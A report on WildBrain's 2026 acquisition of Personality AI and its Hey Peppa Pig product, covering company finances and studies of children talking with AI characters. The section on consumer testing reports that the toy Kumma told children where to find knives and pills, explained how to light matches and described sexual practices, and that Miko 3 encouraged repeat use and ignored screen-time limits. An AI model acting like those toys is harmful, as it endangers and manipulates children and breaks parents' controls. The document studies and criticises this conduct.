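# WildBrain's purchase of Personality AI

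## The deal in brief, and WildBrain before it

On 24 August 2026 WildBrain, a children's and family entertainment company in Toronto, bought Personality AI, a startup that makes fictional characters people can talk with through software. WildBrain paid about US$11 million in cash and one million of its own shares for all of the startup's shares. Later payments, most of which depend on revenue targets, could bring the total to about US$70 million (WildBrain, 2026). John Goscha had founded Personality AI the year before, and the one product WildBrain named was Hey Peppa Pig, which lets children talk with Peppa on Amazon's tablets. WildBrain already helps the owners of well-known characters sell toys, clothes and books, and it wanted to offer those owners AI versions of their characters as well.

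WildBrain's managers expected the purchase to add to earnings within the first year and to bring in recurring revenue at attractive margins. They also gave the usual warning that the benefits might come late or not at all. In the ten months before the deal, WildBrain had closed its television channels, sold its share of its largest brand and paid off its corporate debt.

WildBrain reports its results in Canadian dollars (C$) but priced this purchase in US dollars (US$). In December 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) converted C$630 million to US$457 million, or about 73 US cents per Canadian dollar. At that rate, WildBrain paid about C$15 million in cash for Personality AI. WildBrain's financial year runs from 1 July to 30 June and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 closed on 30 June 2026 and the purchase fell in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

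### How a character earns money

The main brands WildBrain owns are Strawberry Shortcake, Teletubbies, Yo Gabba Gabba!, Inspector Gadget and Degrassi. It also works with partner brands, which belong to other companies that it represents or serves. One character can bring in money in several ways at once, and WildBrain's *Management Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operation* (2026) describes each of them.

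WildBrain's most obvious source of income is its programmes. A streaming service may commission a new series from WildBrain, which keeps the rights. Another company may instead hire WildBrain's studios to make a series, in which case WildBrain earns a fee but usually owns no part of the series. WildBrain also earns money from old series by licensing its library of about 14,000 half-hours to broadcasters and to services such as Netflix, Amazon Prime and Apple TV. Children's animation is well suited to licensing because it is easy to dub and there is always a new audience of small children.

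WildBrain also earns from advertising. It puts its own and other companies' programmes on free channels that it calls the WildBrain Network. Many of these are on YouTube, where automated systems sell most of the advertising. Others are on free streaming services, some of which run scheduled channels (FAST, or free ad-supported streaming television), while others let viewers pick what to watch (AVOD, or advertising-based video on demand). In WildBrain's *Fiscal 2026 Q3 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 14 May, the chief executive, Josh Scherba, told investors that the network had doubled in a year to more than 1,000 channels and that people watched over 17 billion minutes on it every month. He called it "the new kids TV". But WildBrain's revenue from YouTube and from the FAST channels fell in the quarter covered by the call, even though its managers described viewing on both as strong.

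WildBrain also licenses its characters, which means letting other companies use them on products in return for a fee or a share of sales. For example, Hasbro sells Strawberry Shortcake editions of Monopoly and Candy Land, and the toy company Jazwares sells a range of Strawberry Shortcake toys through Walmart. In such deals, the manufacturer makes and distributes the goods, while the character's owner approves the use and collects a royalty. If the goods sell badly, the manufacturer is left with the unsold stock.

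That division of labour makes licensing very profitable for the owner. In the three months to 31 March 2026, licensing brought in C$25.1 million of WildBrain's C$61.2 million in revenue, or about 41%. These figures exclude businesses that WildBrain had closed or sold. After direct costs, WildBrain kept 89 cents of every licensing dollar, compared with 15 cents of every dollar from programmes and advertising. Licensing therefore supplied four fifths of the money left to cover overheads. Licensing revenue rose 35% from a year earlier, while revenue from programmes and advertising fell by a third, mainly because the studios had less work in production that quarter.

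Salaries, offices and other general costs took C$22.2 million of the C$28.0 million that remained after direct costs. WildBrain calls the remaining C$5.8 million adjusted EBITDA, which means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with further items removed by the company's own definition.

Some of the licensing revenue comes from characters WildBrain does not own. Its licensing agency, WildBrain CPLG, finds manufacturers and retailers for WildBrain's and other companies' brands and earns a commission on the licences it sells. If a European clothing firm wants to put Snoopy on a shirt, CPLG arranges the licence and takes a commission, and the royalty goes to the owners of Peanuts. In the spring of 2026 the agency extended its work for Dr. Seuss Enterprises and took on Angry Birds for Europe, the Middle East and Korea. A commission is smaller than a royalty, but the agency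 can add brands without buying or inventing them.

WildBrain's managers describe these businesses as a flywheel, in which a YouTube series makes children fond of a character, which sells toys, and the toys lead children back to the series. Scherba credited this method with growth of nearly 200% for Strawberry Shortcake and more than 60% for Teletubbies in a year, but did not say which measure had grown. The company is working towards the thirtieth anniversary of Teletubbies in 2027 and has a new Teletubbies series for viewers in China, made with the Chinese streaming service iQIYI.

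Personality AI belongs to the licensing side of WildBrain's business. WildBrain wants CPLG to offer its clients an AI version of a character, built once and then placed in toys, apps, tablets or kiosks, and it wants to do the same with the brands it owns. It is less clear whether such a product can earn as much as a board game licence. Once Hasbro has paid to use Strawberry Shortcake, WildBrain has no further costs however often a child plays the game. But a character that composes its answers with a language model uses computing power whenever a child talks to it, and someone has to keep testing and supervising what it says. Much will depend on whether the brand owner, the platform or WildBrain pays for this. WildBrain gave no figures for Personality AI's costs or revenue when it announced the purchase.

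### Where the money came from

A year before the deal, WildBrain could not afford to buy much. It still ran the Family channels, a group of Canadian children's television channels that depended on shrinking subscriber fees and advertising. Television revenue for July to September 2025 was C$4.7 million, down 36% from C$7.3 million a year earlier, according to the trade magazine Playback's *Global licensing drives WildBrain 13% revenue increase in Q1 2026* (2025). WildBrain took the channels off the air on 22 October 2025, and the licences ended on 31 October. The company had to set aside C$5.1 million for severance and for contracts it could no longer use. But the closure also freed WildBrain from Canadian rules on who may own a broadcaster, and the company replaced its several classes of share with a single one.

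Debt was the larger problem. WildBrain (2026) reported leverage, a ratio of debt to earnings, of 4.88 at the end of December 2025. In the nine months to March 2026, the businesses that WildBrain was keeping lost C$79.6 million after C$75.6 million in finance costs, some of which were one-off costs of changing and ending the loans.

WildBrain's way out was to sell its stake in Peanuts, the comic strip by Charles M. Schulz about Charlie Brown and Snoopy. It had bought 80% of the brand in 2017, together with all of Strawberry Shortcake, for C$448 million, and sold 39% of Peanuts to Sony a year later for C$236 million. On 18 December 2025 it agreed to sell Sony its remaining 41% for C$630 million in cash (WildBrain, 2025). Schulz's family kept its 20%, and Sony now owns the rest.

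WildBrain had good financial reasons to sell its stake in Peanuts, its largest brand. The stake had added C$43 million to the company's EBITDA in fiscal 2025, or C$27 million without certain accounting benefits that came from including Peanuts in the group's results. Interest on WildBrain's debt was about C$50 million a year, more than the stake earned, and the price on offer was nearly fifteen times the C$43 million.

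The sale closed on 2 March 2026. According to WildBrain's *Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), adjustments reduced the price from C$630 million to C$618.0 million, and the company paid C$550.7 million the same day to repay all its debt under its main credit agreement. Nick Gawne, the chief financial officer, put the preliminary net proceeds after this repayment, fees and other closing costs at about C$48 million. The company had forecast at least C$40 million in December. At the end of March, WildBrain had C$112.9 million in cash and still owed C$38.8 million in short-term borrowing. This borrowing was secured on particular productions and the tax credits due on them, which is a normal way to finance a series while the studio is making it.

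WildBrain no longer owns Peanuts but still works on it as a partner. CPLG remains the brand's exclusive licensing agent in Europe, the Middle East, China and most of the rest of Asia and the Pacific. WildBrain's studio makes the new programmes and a feature film for Apple TV, and the company still manages the Snoopy channel on YouTube. The agency work alone earned C$13.3 million in commissions in the nine months to March 2026. That is useful income, but it depends on contracts that will eventually come up for renewal, and any rise in Snoopy's value now benefits Sony and the Schulz family.

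Peanuts had brought in C$229.7 million over those nine months, more than the C$190.7 million from everything WildBrain kept. This comparison overstates Peanuts' importance a little, because WildBrain had counted all of the brand's revenue while owning only 41% of it, and because a renewed deal with Apple TV for old Peanuts programmes raised the total. Adjusted EBITDA attributable to WildBrain's shareholders is a fairer measure, and the channels and Peanuts together supplied C$44.8 million of the C$69.6 million total, almost two thirds. The sale left WildBrain solvent and simpler but much smaller, with good reason to look for something new to sell.

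### What WildBrain planned to do with it

When WildBrain announced the Peanuts sale, it told investors that it expected to have the capacity to invest about C$50 million to C$100 million in growth. That was more than the cash the sale would leave, because the company was also counting on interest savings and what it called an optimized capital structure, a phrase that normally leaves room for some new borrowing. The uses it listed were the brands it owns outright, the advertising network, "emerging technologies", share buybacks and "disciplined bolt-on acquisitions", which are small purchases that fit onto an existing business.

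Personality AI matches that last description, and at about C$15 million in cash it was well within the company's means. But the purchase did not obviously follow from the company's plans for technology. When the sale closed, WildBrain (2026) described technology and automation as ways to run the company more efficiently. In May Gawne described six projects already under way on finance systems, company data and the automation of routine work, which were meant to reduce overheads from 2027. Asked how the company would balance buybacks against other spending, Gawne said it could keep buying back shares while investing in technology and programmes, and could also consider acquisitions. Neither WildBrain nor Gawne mentioned characters that talk to children in these statements.

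Some of the money went back to shareholders. On 10 April 2026 WildBrain began a one-year buyback of up to 11,418,541 shares, about a tenth of those held by the public. Buying started slowly, with a first recorded purchase of 358,600 shares for C$542,310, or about C$1.51 each, and a total of more than 600,000 by the middle of May. WildBrain had 211.6 million shares in issue on the day it bought Personality AI, about 2.2 million fewer than at the end of March (WildBrain, 2026). The shares closed that day at C$1.47, which valued the company at about C$311 million, less than half of what Sony had paid for 41% of Peanuts.

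When WildBrain bought Personality AI, a startup in a business new to it, investors had no current official estimate of what the rest of the company would earn. WildBrain had suspended its financial guidance for fiscal 2026 when it announced the Peanuts sale, and it kept the suspension in place in February and again in May. In WildBrain's *Correction from Source* (2026), the amended release of its results for January to March, it said this was because the company was changing shape and its spending on reorganisation and automation was at too early a stage to predict. It expected to resume guidance for fiscal 2027. There was nothing improper in the suspension, and a forecast that included Peanuts would have been useless after the sale.

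Earlier in 2026, before the purchase, viewers found faults in WildBrain's AI-assisted restoration of one of its old programmes, *The Super Mario Bros. Super Show!*, and the company replied to the criticism. An editor can watch a whole restored episode before release and correct it afterwards if necessary, but can't do this with a character that makes up its answers while talking to someone who may be four years old.

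## What studies found when children talked with characters, 2022 to 2026

A scripted character recognises what a child says but replies only with lines that people wrote in advance. A generative character uses a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a huge amount of text and composes each answer on the spot. The best evidence that children learn from talking with a character comes from scripted ones, while most of the alarming reports concern generative toys.

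### One question, two answers

Suppose a five-year-old is watching a cartoon in which a snake sheds its skin, and asks the main character, "Does it hurt?" If the character is scripted, software turns the child's words into text and compares them with the replies the writers expected. The writers expected children to explain why the skin comes off, so the question doesn't match any of those replies, and the character gives a hint instead. In *Elinor Wonders Why*, an American science cartoon about a curious young rabbit, the hint is about a friend's clothes: "Ari's shirt is too tight and it doesn't fit him anymore!" Someone has checked every word of that hint, but it doesn't answer the child's question.

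A generative character would probably answer the question, perhaps by saying that shedding feels like pulling off a tight sock. The child could ask whether her own skin will come off, whether snakes die and what happens afterwards, and she would get a reply each time. Nobody would have read those replies before she heard them, and another child with the same questions might hear something different. The maker can only give the model instructions and filter its replies.

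A script can support a lot of conversation. Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel introduced in 2015, sent recordings of a child's voice to a server, where software picked the most relevant reply from thousands of prepared lines. The doll could also bring up details from a conversation weeks earlier. Mattel withdrew it after complaints about hacking and privacy (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025). Scripting a toy's replies does not protect the privacy of what a child tells it.

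### The experiments with Elinor

Television characters have pretended to listen to children for decades. Dora the Explorer, for example, asks a question, waits a few seconds and gives the same reply whatever the child says. Ying Xu, then a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, worked with PBS Kids, the children's service of American public television, on a version of the character Elinor that would respond to the child's answer.

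Elinor stops about ten times in an episode of roughly eleven minutes to ask the viewer a question. In The Conversation, Xu gave the example of a ketchup bottle that won't pour. Elinor asks why the ketchup isn't coming out, and many children say that it's stuck. She agrees, then asks whether the ketchup is too goopy or too runny. Elinor confirms a right answer and explains a little more. If the answer is wrong, she offers a hint or a choice of answers, and if that fails too, she gives the explanation herself. If a child stays silent, she offers some encouragement before the story moves on.

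The first results came from *Elinor's Talking to Me!* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022). The researchers began by watching 20 children aged four to six use the videos at home. The children answered 93% of Elinor's questions, often in a few words but sometimes with a whole line of reasoning. The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with 77 other children of the same ages. About half watched the conversational version of an episode on thick and runny liquids, and the rest watched the ordinary broadcast. In a test straight afterwards, the children who had talked with Elinor averaged 16.0 points out of 28, against 13.5 for the others. The difference was roughly equal to answering one more question correctly without help. Observers rated the two groups as about equally engaged.

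This first experiment did not show whether children gained from Elinor's replies or only from her questions. Xu, He and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows* by adding a version in the style of Dora, in which Elinor asked the same questions but waited ten seconds and gave a generic reply. They recruited 275 children, nearly all Hispanic or Latino, at a charter school in the western United States, and 246 finished the study. The children averaged just over six years old. Each watched two episodes, one about what makes a cardboard car go fast and one about snakes shedding their skin, and took a test after each.

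Children who had a real exchange with Elinor averaged 28.4 points out of 45 across the two tests. Those who got only generic replies averaged 26.9, and those who watched the broadcast version averaged 25.1. After adjusting for age, language and earlier knowledge of science, children who had a real exchange scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who watched the broadcast. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a child from the middle of the group to ahead of about 63 in every 100. This is a useful but modest gain for a little over 20 minutes of television.

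Children who heard Elinor's questions and generic replies scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the broadcast group, which was about half of the total gain. Replies to what the child had said added another 0.16. That second difference was only just statistically significant, and it narrowly lost significance when the researchers put back four children with unusually low scores. The evidence is therefore fairly solid that a talking character beats ordinary television, but weaker that she must understand the child.

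The effect on how children talked was clearer. Children answered 78% of Elinor's first questions when her replies were responsive, compared with 69% when they were generic. The two groups did not differ significantly on the very first question, but as the episodes went on, children became more willing to answer the responsive Elinor, while interest in the generic one fell slightly. Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Carter and others with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. When a hidden experimenter timed Mickey's praise to come just as a child finished speaking, children answered 73% of his questions instead of 35%.

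PBS Kids and Xu, who had moved to the University of Michigan, used the method in a newer series, *Lyla in the Loop*, about a seven-year-old girl who solves everyday problems with her family and a fantastical sidekick. Xu's team again wrote the dialogue to fit each episode's lesson. This time they worked on longer exchanges, pictures that help a child find the words, and support for children who speak two languages. They planned to give 200 children access in autumn 2024 and release the episodes more widely afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M researcher designs interactive dialogues for AI-assisted cartoon*.

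### Why a generative character needs its own evidence

These results don't prove that AI characters in general teach children, because Elinor had very little freedom. Researchers wrote her lines, advisers at PBS Kids checked the science, and the software only chose which prepared reply to play. In the home tests, it put 89% of children's answers in the right category. When it failed, Elinor gave a bland all-purpose reply, and she never praised a wrong answer. Generative characters have no such limit on how bad a mistake can be.

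The lesson mattered too. It had a right answer, that the car went faster because of its new shape, and each of Elinor's hints led back to it. With hints, the share of her questions that children answered correctly rose from 45% to 54%. A character that chats about whatever a child likes has no right answer to guide the child towards. A company could give a generative character a lesson plan, but somebody would have to test whether the character followed it.

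The experiments were also short and closely supervised. In the larger trial, an adult sat in the corner of the room, each child watched two episodes once, and the researchers tested learning immediately afterward with questions they had written about those episodes. They did not test what the children remembered a week later, or whether months with a responsive character would make a child happier or lonelier.

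A generative character might teach better than a scripted one. Scripting a branch for every likely answer takes a great deal of work, and sorting answers into broad categories misses details of what a child has understood. In the early tests, Elinor treated a correct answer in Spanish as a mistake because her software recognised only English. A language model could easily handle answers in Spanish. Xu and colleagues saw this potential, but thought it might be premature to use generative AI widely in children's media before further research on its safety and educational value.

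### What testers got generative toys to say

By late 2025 several toy companies were selling soft toys and small robots that ran on commercial language models, some for children as young as three. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published that November. Curio's Grok is a stuffed rocket for ages three to twelve, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. FoloToy's Kumma is a teddy bear, and Miko 3 is a wheeled robot with a screen, for ages five to ten. The fourth, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to test.

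The testers were adults. They set the user's age to five where the toy allowed it, then asked where to find knives, matches, pills, guns and plastic bags. They asked about sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they wanted to leave.

Grok and Miko 3 mostly deflected the dangerous questions, but both suggested where to find plastic bags, and Miko 3 also suggested where to find matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and bags. When the testers switched Kumma to a different language model, it explained step by step how to light a match, with a warning that matches were for grown-ups. Miko 3 also sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as the name of a violent video game and began to talk about the game.

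The worst conversations were long ones with Kumma. In one, the bear had been chatting about Peppa Pig and ideas for a date when a tester introduced a sexual term. Kumma explained it at length and asked the tester a question in return. In other conversations it described sexual practices in detail and raised subjects the tester had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues admit that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, so parents can learn only a limited amount from the test about everyday use. The failure is still serious because the bear added to the sexual content instead of changing the subject.

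Conversation length seems to have been part of the problem. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and OpenAI had acknowledged a few months earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Miko 3 normally did not retain one remark by the time of the next, so a tester could not gradually steer the conversation. Grok, also a generative toy, had longer conversations, and its limits held.

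OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma and changed it after an internal safety audit, as The National (2025) also reported. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, the bear was back on sale by December, and PIRG found that it no longer gave lessons on matches or sexual practices. A maker can therefore correct such faults quickly, but in this case an outside group had to find them after the toy had gone on sale.

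The other makers defended their products. Curio said in a statement that it was working on the concerns and had "meticulously designed" guardrails, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Miko told reporters it used its own conversational model instead of a general one such as ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, promised more testing and stronger filters, according to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. PIRG's testers had not been able to determine which model Miko 3 ran on.

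In January 2026, researchers at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, tested Miko 3 again, along with Bondu and Curio's Grem, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). They used accounts set to ages between six and thirteen and judged 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children, including risky advice, mature subjects and unsafe role play. They advised against such toys for children aged five and under and urged caution up to the age of twelve.

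The 27% is not the share of bad replies a child would hear at home, because the researchers mixed free play with questions chosen to expose weaknesses. In Common Sense Media's own survey of parents, only 4% of those whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. The group took the gap as a sign that parents miss a lot, and they surely miss some of it, since a third of these parents were unsure. But we can't tell from either figure how common the problem is, because the researchers were looking for bad replies and the parents were often out of earshot.

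Curio responded that AI for children carries "a heightened responsibility", while the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply to Education Week's questions for *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). In the same survey, 49% of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under had bought an AI toy or were considering one.

### Watching young children play

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published what they called the first systematic study of how generative AI toys may influence development up to the age of five. They filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, another soft toy from Curio. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk. They also surveyed people who work with young children and held discussion groups with them and with charity leaders.

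The problems here were mostly clumsy mistakes. Gabbo mistook parents' voices for the child's, ignored interruptions and was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Another three-year-old said "I'm sad", but the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo reminded the child to follow "the guidelines provided", according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Several children became visibly frustrated.

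A safety filter may well have produced that last reply. If so, the filter worked as intended and still gave a small child a bad answer. PIRG's tests could not have found this problem, because asking a toy about knives shows whether it refuses when it should, not whether it wrongly refuses a child's affection.

The researchers observed real children directly, but fourteen children are too few to show how often such things happen, and the study had no comparison group playing with an ordinary toy. Most of the parents and educators thought these toys could help children learn to communicate, but the researchers collected only opinions on that point and did not measure anyone's language. In the preprint *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, early-years workers likewise saw a possible role for the toys in language but thought friendship was an unsuitable role for a toy.

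### Attachment to a character

A company that puts a well-known character into a generative AI product starts with an advantage over the makers of Gabbo and Kumma, because many children already love the character. Critics worry that if the character also remembers a child's name, answers at any hour and expresses affection, it could take up time and trust that should go to parents and friends. Mitch Prinstein, of the American Psychological Association, told a US Senate committee that the effects of bots interfering with a young child's bond with its carers were unknown "but likely damaging". He based this on psychological theories about early bonds, since nobody had yet followed children who grew up with such toys.

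After watching Elinor, a talking character, the 20 children in the first home study mostly agreed that she wanted to be their friend and would be upset if they didn't help her. Asked why Elinor wanted to make friends, one child answered, "because I had helped her, and she was happy." Elinor was scripted to teach science, so a script does not prevent children from crediting a character with feelings. However, the researchers did not put these questions to children who had watched the ordinary cartoon, and some of them might have said the same.

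In London, children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might only be vivid imagination, which children also bring to stuffed animals. But a talking toy, unlike a stuffed animal, can object when a child puts it down. When PIRG's testers asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it said it would be "very sad", and when a tester said "I want to play with my friends", it started a nursery-rhyme video. Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. At other times, both toys simply said goodbye. These replies are better evidence about the toys' design than about harm to children, because the testers were adults.

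The reply to the critics is that a character can talk without acting as a companion. Sonia Tiwari, a children's media researcher interviewed by Children and Screens, treats companionship as only one possible use of an AI character, alongside teaching and entertainment. Tiwari points out that picture books and board games end, whereas a conversation with an open-ended toy can go on forever. A designer could add an ending by having the character finish a story or ask a fixed number of questions, then say goodbye. Common Sense Media, though critical of the toys it tested, allows that a better toy could in theory help children if it avoided emotional dependence, supplemented human company and made clear that it was a machine. The tested toys did not meet those conditions.

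Elinor is the best support for this reply, because the episodes ended after about eleven minutes and the children learned something. Xu and colleagues suspect that affection helped, since other research suggests that children pay more attention to information from a character they feel close to. One parent in the home study noticed that a six-year-old who already knew the cartoon joined in at once, while a four-year-old needed time to warm up. If affection does help children learn, designers can't remove attachment without making a familiar character a less effective teacher.

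None of the experiments measured dependence, so the learning scores are not evidence that a time limit prevents it. To test that, researchers would need to give some children a familiar character that stops after a set time and others one that talks for as long as they like. They would then need to follow both groups for months, recording how the children behave when the character stops and how much they play with other people.

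How the maker earns money also matters. PBS Kids had no reason to keep a child talking after the lesson, but Miko sells a subscription at US$14.99 a month, and its robot suggests paid content to children without one. It also gives them virtual gems for coming back every day. Parents seem to want something different. In Common Sense Media's survey, 70% said helping their child learn was very or extremely important in an AI toy, and only 22% wanted the toy to be a companion.

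Miko advertised screen-time controls to parents who paid for the subscription. PIRG's testers bought one and set a maximum of 30 minutes a day with a break every 15 minutes, but the robot kept running past both limits. The controls covered only the children's area of the phone app. In a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour, the app showed 19 minutes.

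## Personality AI and Hey Peppa Pig, 2025 to 2026

Personality AI also promises time limits, moderated conversations and age-appropriate knowledge. The startup was less than twenty months old when WildBrain bought it, and its best-known product, Hey Peppa Pig, had been available for about eight months.

### A founder from outside children's media

John Goscha studied entrepreneurship and economics at Babson College, near Boston, and has started companies in several unrelated industries. Goscha Golf made customised golf equipment, and IdeaPaint let people write on smooth surfaces with dry-erase markers. The Org, a professional profile site, also lists the Finally Light Bulb Company, which developed energy-efficient lighting, and Lucidity Lights. According to VentureBeat's *John Goscha, Native Voice*, his companies had raised more than US$100 million.

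Native Voice, which Goscha founded in 2020, is the closest to his present business. A brand with its own voice assistant often had to offer it deep inside an app or through a bigger assistant. Goscha's software let one device run several assistants at once, each with its own wake word, the spoken name that makes a device start listening. In 2022 he announced a project with Amazon and the headphone maker Skullcandy, according to *John Goscha CEO of Native Voice on Simultaneous Access* (2022), an episode of the Voicebot podcast.

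In 2025 he founded Personality AI to do something similar for fictional characters. Thiessen reported in *WildBrain acquires tech developer Personality AI in $11M U.S. deal* that the company had its headquarters in Los Angeles. Personality AI describes its team as AI engineers, child development experts and entertainment producers with long experience of children's media. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *WildBrain buys Personality AI in deal that could top US$70M* that only 11 staff moved to WildBrain with the deal. WildBrain did not say how many of them work on child development.

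Amazon chose the startup in 2025 to develop a generative AI platform for Amazon Kids+. Subscribers get more than 10,000 books, films and programmes for children aged 3 to 12, according to Common Sense Media's *Amazon Kids*. Amazon offers the service in nine countries, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan. Amazon was an excellent first customer for a company with no record of its own. It has a team that works with parents and experts on children's online safety, and it had good reason to check a supplier carefully. But WildBrain did not say what Amazon had checked, so the contract shows little more than that Amazon was satisfied.

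Amazon had earlier taken a more cautious approach with Explore with Alexa, a feature that gives children facts and trivia questions. It planned to have a language model turn trusted reference material into tens of thousands of possible responses, which children's writers would help review before Amazon added them to the feature. Amazon described this as generative AI, although the model wrote the responses before any child joined the conversation. WildBrain also calls Personality AI's technology generative, but has not said how much of Peppa's dialogue the software generates during a conversation. Personality AI's promise of "moderated interactions" suggests that at least some of it is generated live, since lines reviewed in advance would need much less moderation.

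### Peppa learns to answer

Hasbro, the American toy company that owns Peppa Pig, had been experimenting with talking characters itself. According to the newsletter SEG3, an engineer named Jim Heys connected a language model to a Ouija board so that the pointer moved by itself. Hasbro ran it for 72 hours over Halloween and logged 250,000 interactions. The team then built a talking fox with a British accent and a roughly sketched personality. The fox worked technically, but nobody recognised it or knew what it should say, so the team tried Peppa.

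A famous character solves that problem because children already know who she is. Peppa is a cheerful little pig who jumps in muddy puddles and bosses her younger brother about. This gives the developers plenty of material, but it also means a reply can be safe and still be out of character.

Hasbro and Amazon had already introduced a Peppa Pig edition of Amazon's Fire tablet in the US in October 2025 (Cap, 2025, *Amazon Debuts New PEPPA PIG Fire Tablet for Kids*). That autumn Hasbro also put Peppa on Cameo Kids, where families order video messages for birthdays and other occasions. An AI voice speaks these messages, according to Hasbro's *Peppa Pig Joins Cameo Kids to Deliver Personalized Video Messages*. A recorded greeting is much easier to control than a conversation because the child cannot ask it questions.

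Hey Peppa Pig followed in December 2025 on Fire Kids tablets, through Amazon Kids+. Personality AI created it and developed it with Hasbro. Children talk with Peppa while they play games and do activities inspired by the television series. Cartoon Brew, an animation trade publication, calls Hey Peppa Pig the startup's biggest project so far.

WildBrain has described the product only in these general terms. A game can keep a conversation within narrow limits, for instance by having Peppa ask the child to choose a colour or count some ducks. That would make the product somewhat like Elinor, whose questions had right answers and whose episodes ended. If a child can ignore the game and ask Peppa anything, the product is much closer to the generative toys that testers criticised. WildBrain did not say which of these Hey Peppa Pig resembles, how many children had used it, how long they stayed or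 what parents thought of it. It called the product "proven", citing as evidence the launch itself and the names of Amazon and Hasbro.

### How a generative voice character works

Most talking characters use several programs that run in sequence. SMPTE's *Using AI to Create Believable, Conversational Virtual Characters* (2022) summarises a design by three researchers at WarnerMedia, in which one program turns speech into text, another interprets the text, a third writes an answer and a fourth speaks it. The programs are loosely connected, so a developer can replace one without rebuilding the rest. A modern language model can both interpret the text and write the answer, and a maker of children's products would normally add safety checks before and after it. Personality AI has not published its design, which may differ.

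Suppose a four-year-old is playing a counting game with a character built this way. Her hamster, Biscuit, died yesterday. She stops counting and says, "Biscuit died. When is he coming back?"

The first program turns her voice into text. Small children are harder to understand than adults because they mispronounce words, stop halfway through a sentence and talk while the television is on. If the program writes "biscuit tied" instead of "biscuit died", everything that follows will be about the wrong subject. Even a perfect transcript doesn't show that Biscuit is a hamster, so the character might confuse the girl by replying that it loves biscuits.

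The software then checks the text. It may look for forbidden words, or use a small model trained to recognise subjects such as violence, sex and self-harm. If it finds one, it can skip the language model and play a prepared line, such as "Let's talk about something else!" The word "died" could easily trigger that response, so the character would brush off a grieving child while following its instructions to avoid a dangerous subject. A looser check would let her question through, along with more questions that the character should not answer.

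The language model then receives the girl's words, along with instructions that describe the character, how it speaks and what it must never do. The software may also search a knowledge base, a limited collection of approved facts and stories, and add any passages that seem relevant. The knowledge base for a counting game might contain the names of the character's friends and the rules of the game, but nothing about dead pets.

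A knowledge base narrows what a character talks about, but it does not remove what the language model learned in training. Voices of VR's *Inworld.ai for Dynamic NPC Characters with Knowledge, Memory, & Robust Narrative Controls*, a 2023 podcast interview, introduces a platform that lets game designers limit what a character can draw on. Developers can tell the model to stay within the approved material, and it usually will. But when the material contains no answer, the model may still make up a plausible one. In this case, a bad reply would be "Don't worry, he'll be back soon!", which suits a cheerful character but is untrue. A good reply would be short and kind, and would send the girl to an adult.

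A second check examines the answer before the child hears it. It would probably stop an obscene reply or one that tells the child where the matches are. However, "he'll be back soon" contains no forbidden word or subject, so the software could stop it only by recognising that the sentence is false and that a bereaved child might believe it. The developers could use a second language model to check each reply, but this takes time, and a four-year-old who hears nothing for three seconds will often start talking again.

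Finally, a synthetic voice speaks the approved words. The wrong tone can spoil a good answer, for example if the voice giggles while saying "I'm sorry about Biscuit." *OmniCharacter*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, describes an attempt to match a character's voice and emotions to its words by handling speech and language together. A combined system could sound more natural, but it might be harder to supervise if it starts speaking before a separate program has checked the whole sentence.

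Any time limit runs independently of this sequence. If it runs out just after the girl asks about Biscuit, the character can say goodbye at once or answer her first. The company has to choose between these, and that choice needs testing with children as much as the character's answers do.

### Promises without numbers

WildBrain has named several of Personality AI's safeguards. "Age-appropriate knowledge bases" apply when the language model composes its answer, and "moderated interactions" presumably means checks on what the child says, what Peppa says, or both. WildBrain also lists time limits, child development experts and "layered quality control". It says the products encourage interaction "but not co-dependence", which directly addresses the worry about attachment.

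These measures are sensible and address faults in other companies' toys, but WildBrain described them too briefly for a parent to judge them. It did not say how long the time limits are, whether parents can change them, or whether a child can start again straight away. It did not say whether the moderation is automatic or whether people ever review conversations. It also did not explain whether the child development experts wrote Peppa's instructions, tested her with children or only advised on the design.

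WildBrain also describes the products as "rigorously tested" but gives no results. It has not named the language model that Personality AI uses, which an outsider would want to know because the teddy bear Kumma became more dangerous when testers switched its model. Nobody has published error rates for misheard words, false answers or unsuitable replies that got past the checks. Hemmadi therefore reports the guardrails as the startup's claim, and notes that other AI developers whose products minors used have faced lawsuits.

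Personality AI could publish test results without revealing how its software works. These could include how many children of each age took part, how often the software misheard them and how adults rated its answers to unexpected questions. The company has good reasons to withhold a full list of its filters, which would help people get around them, and its instructions for Peppa, which competitors would like to read, but neither reason applies to test results.

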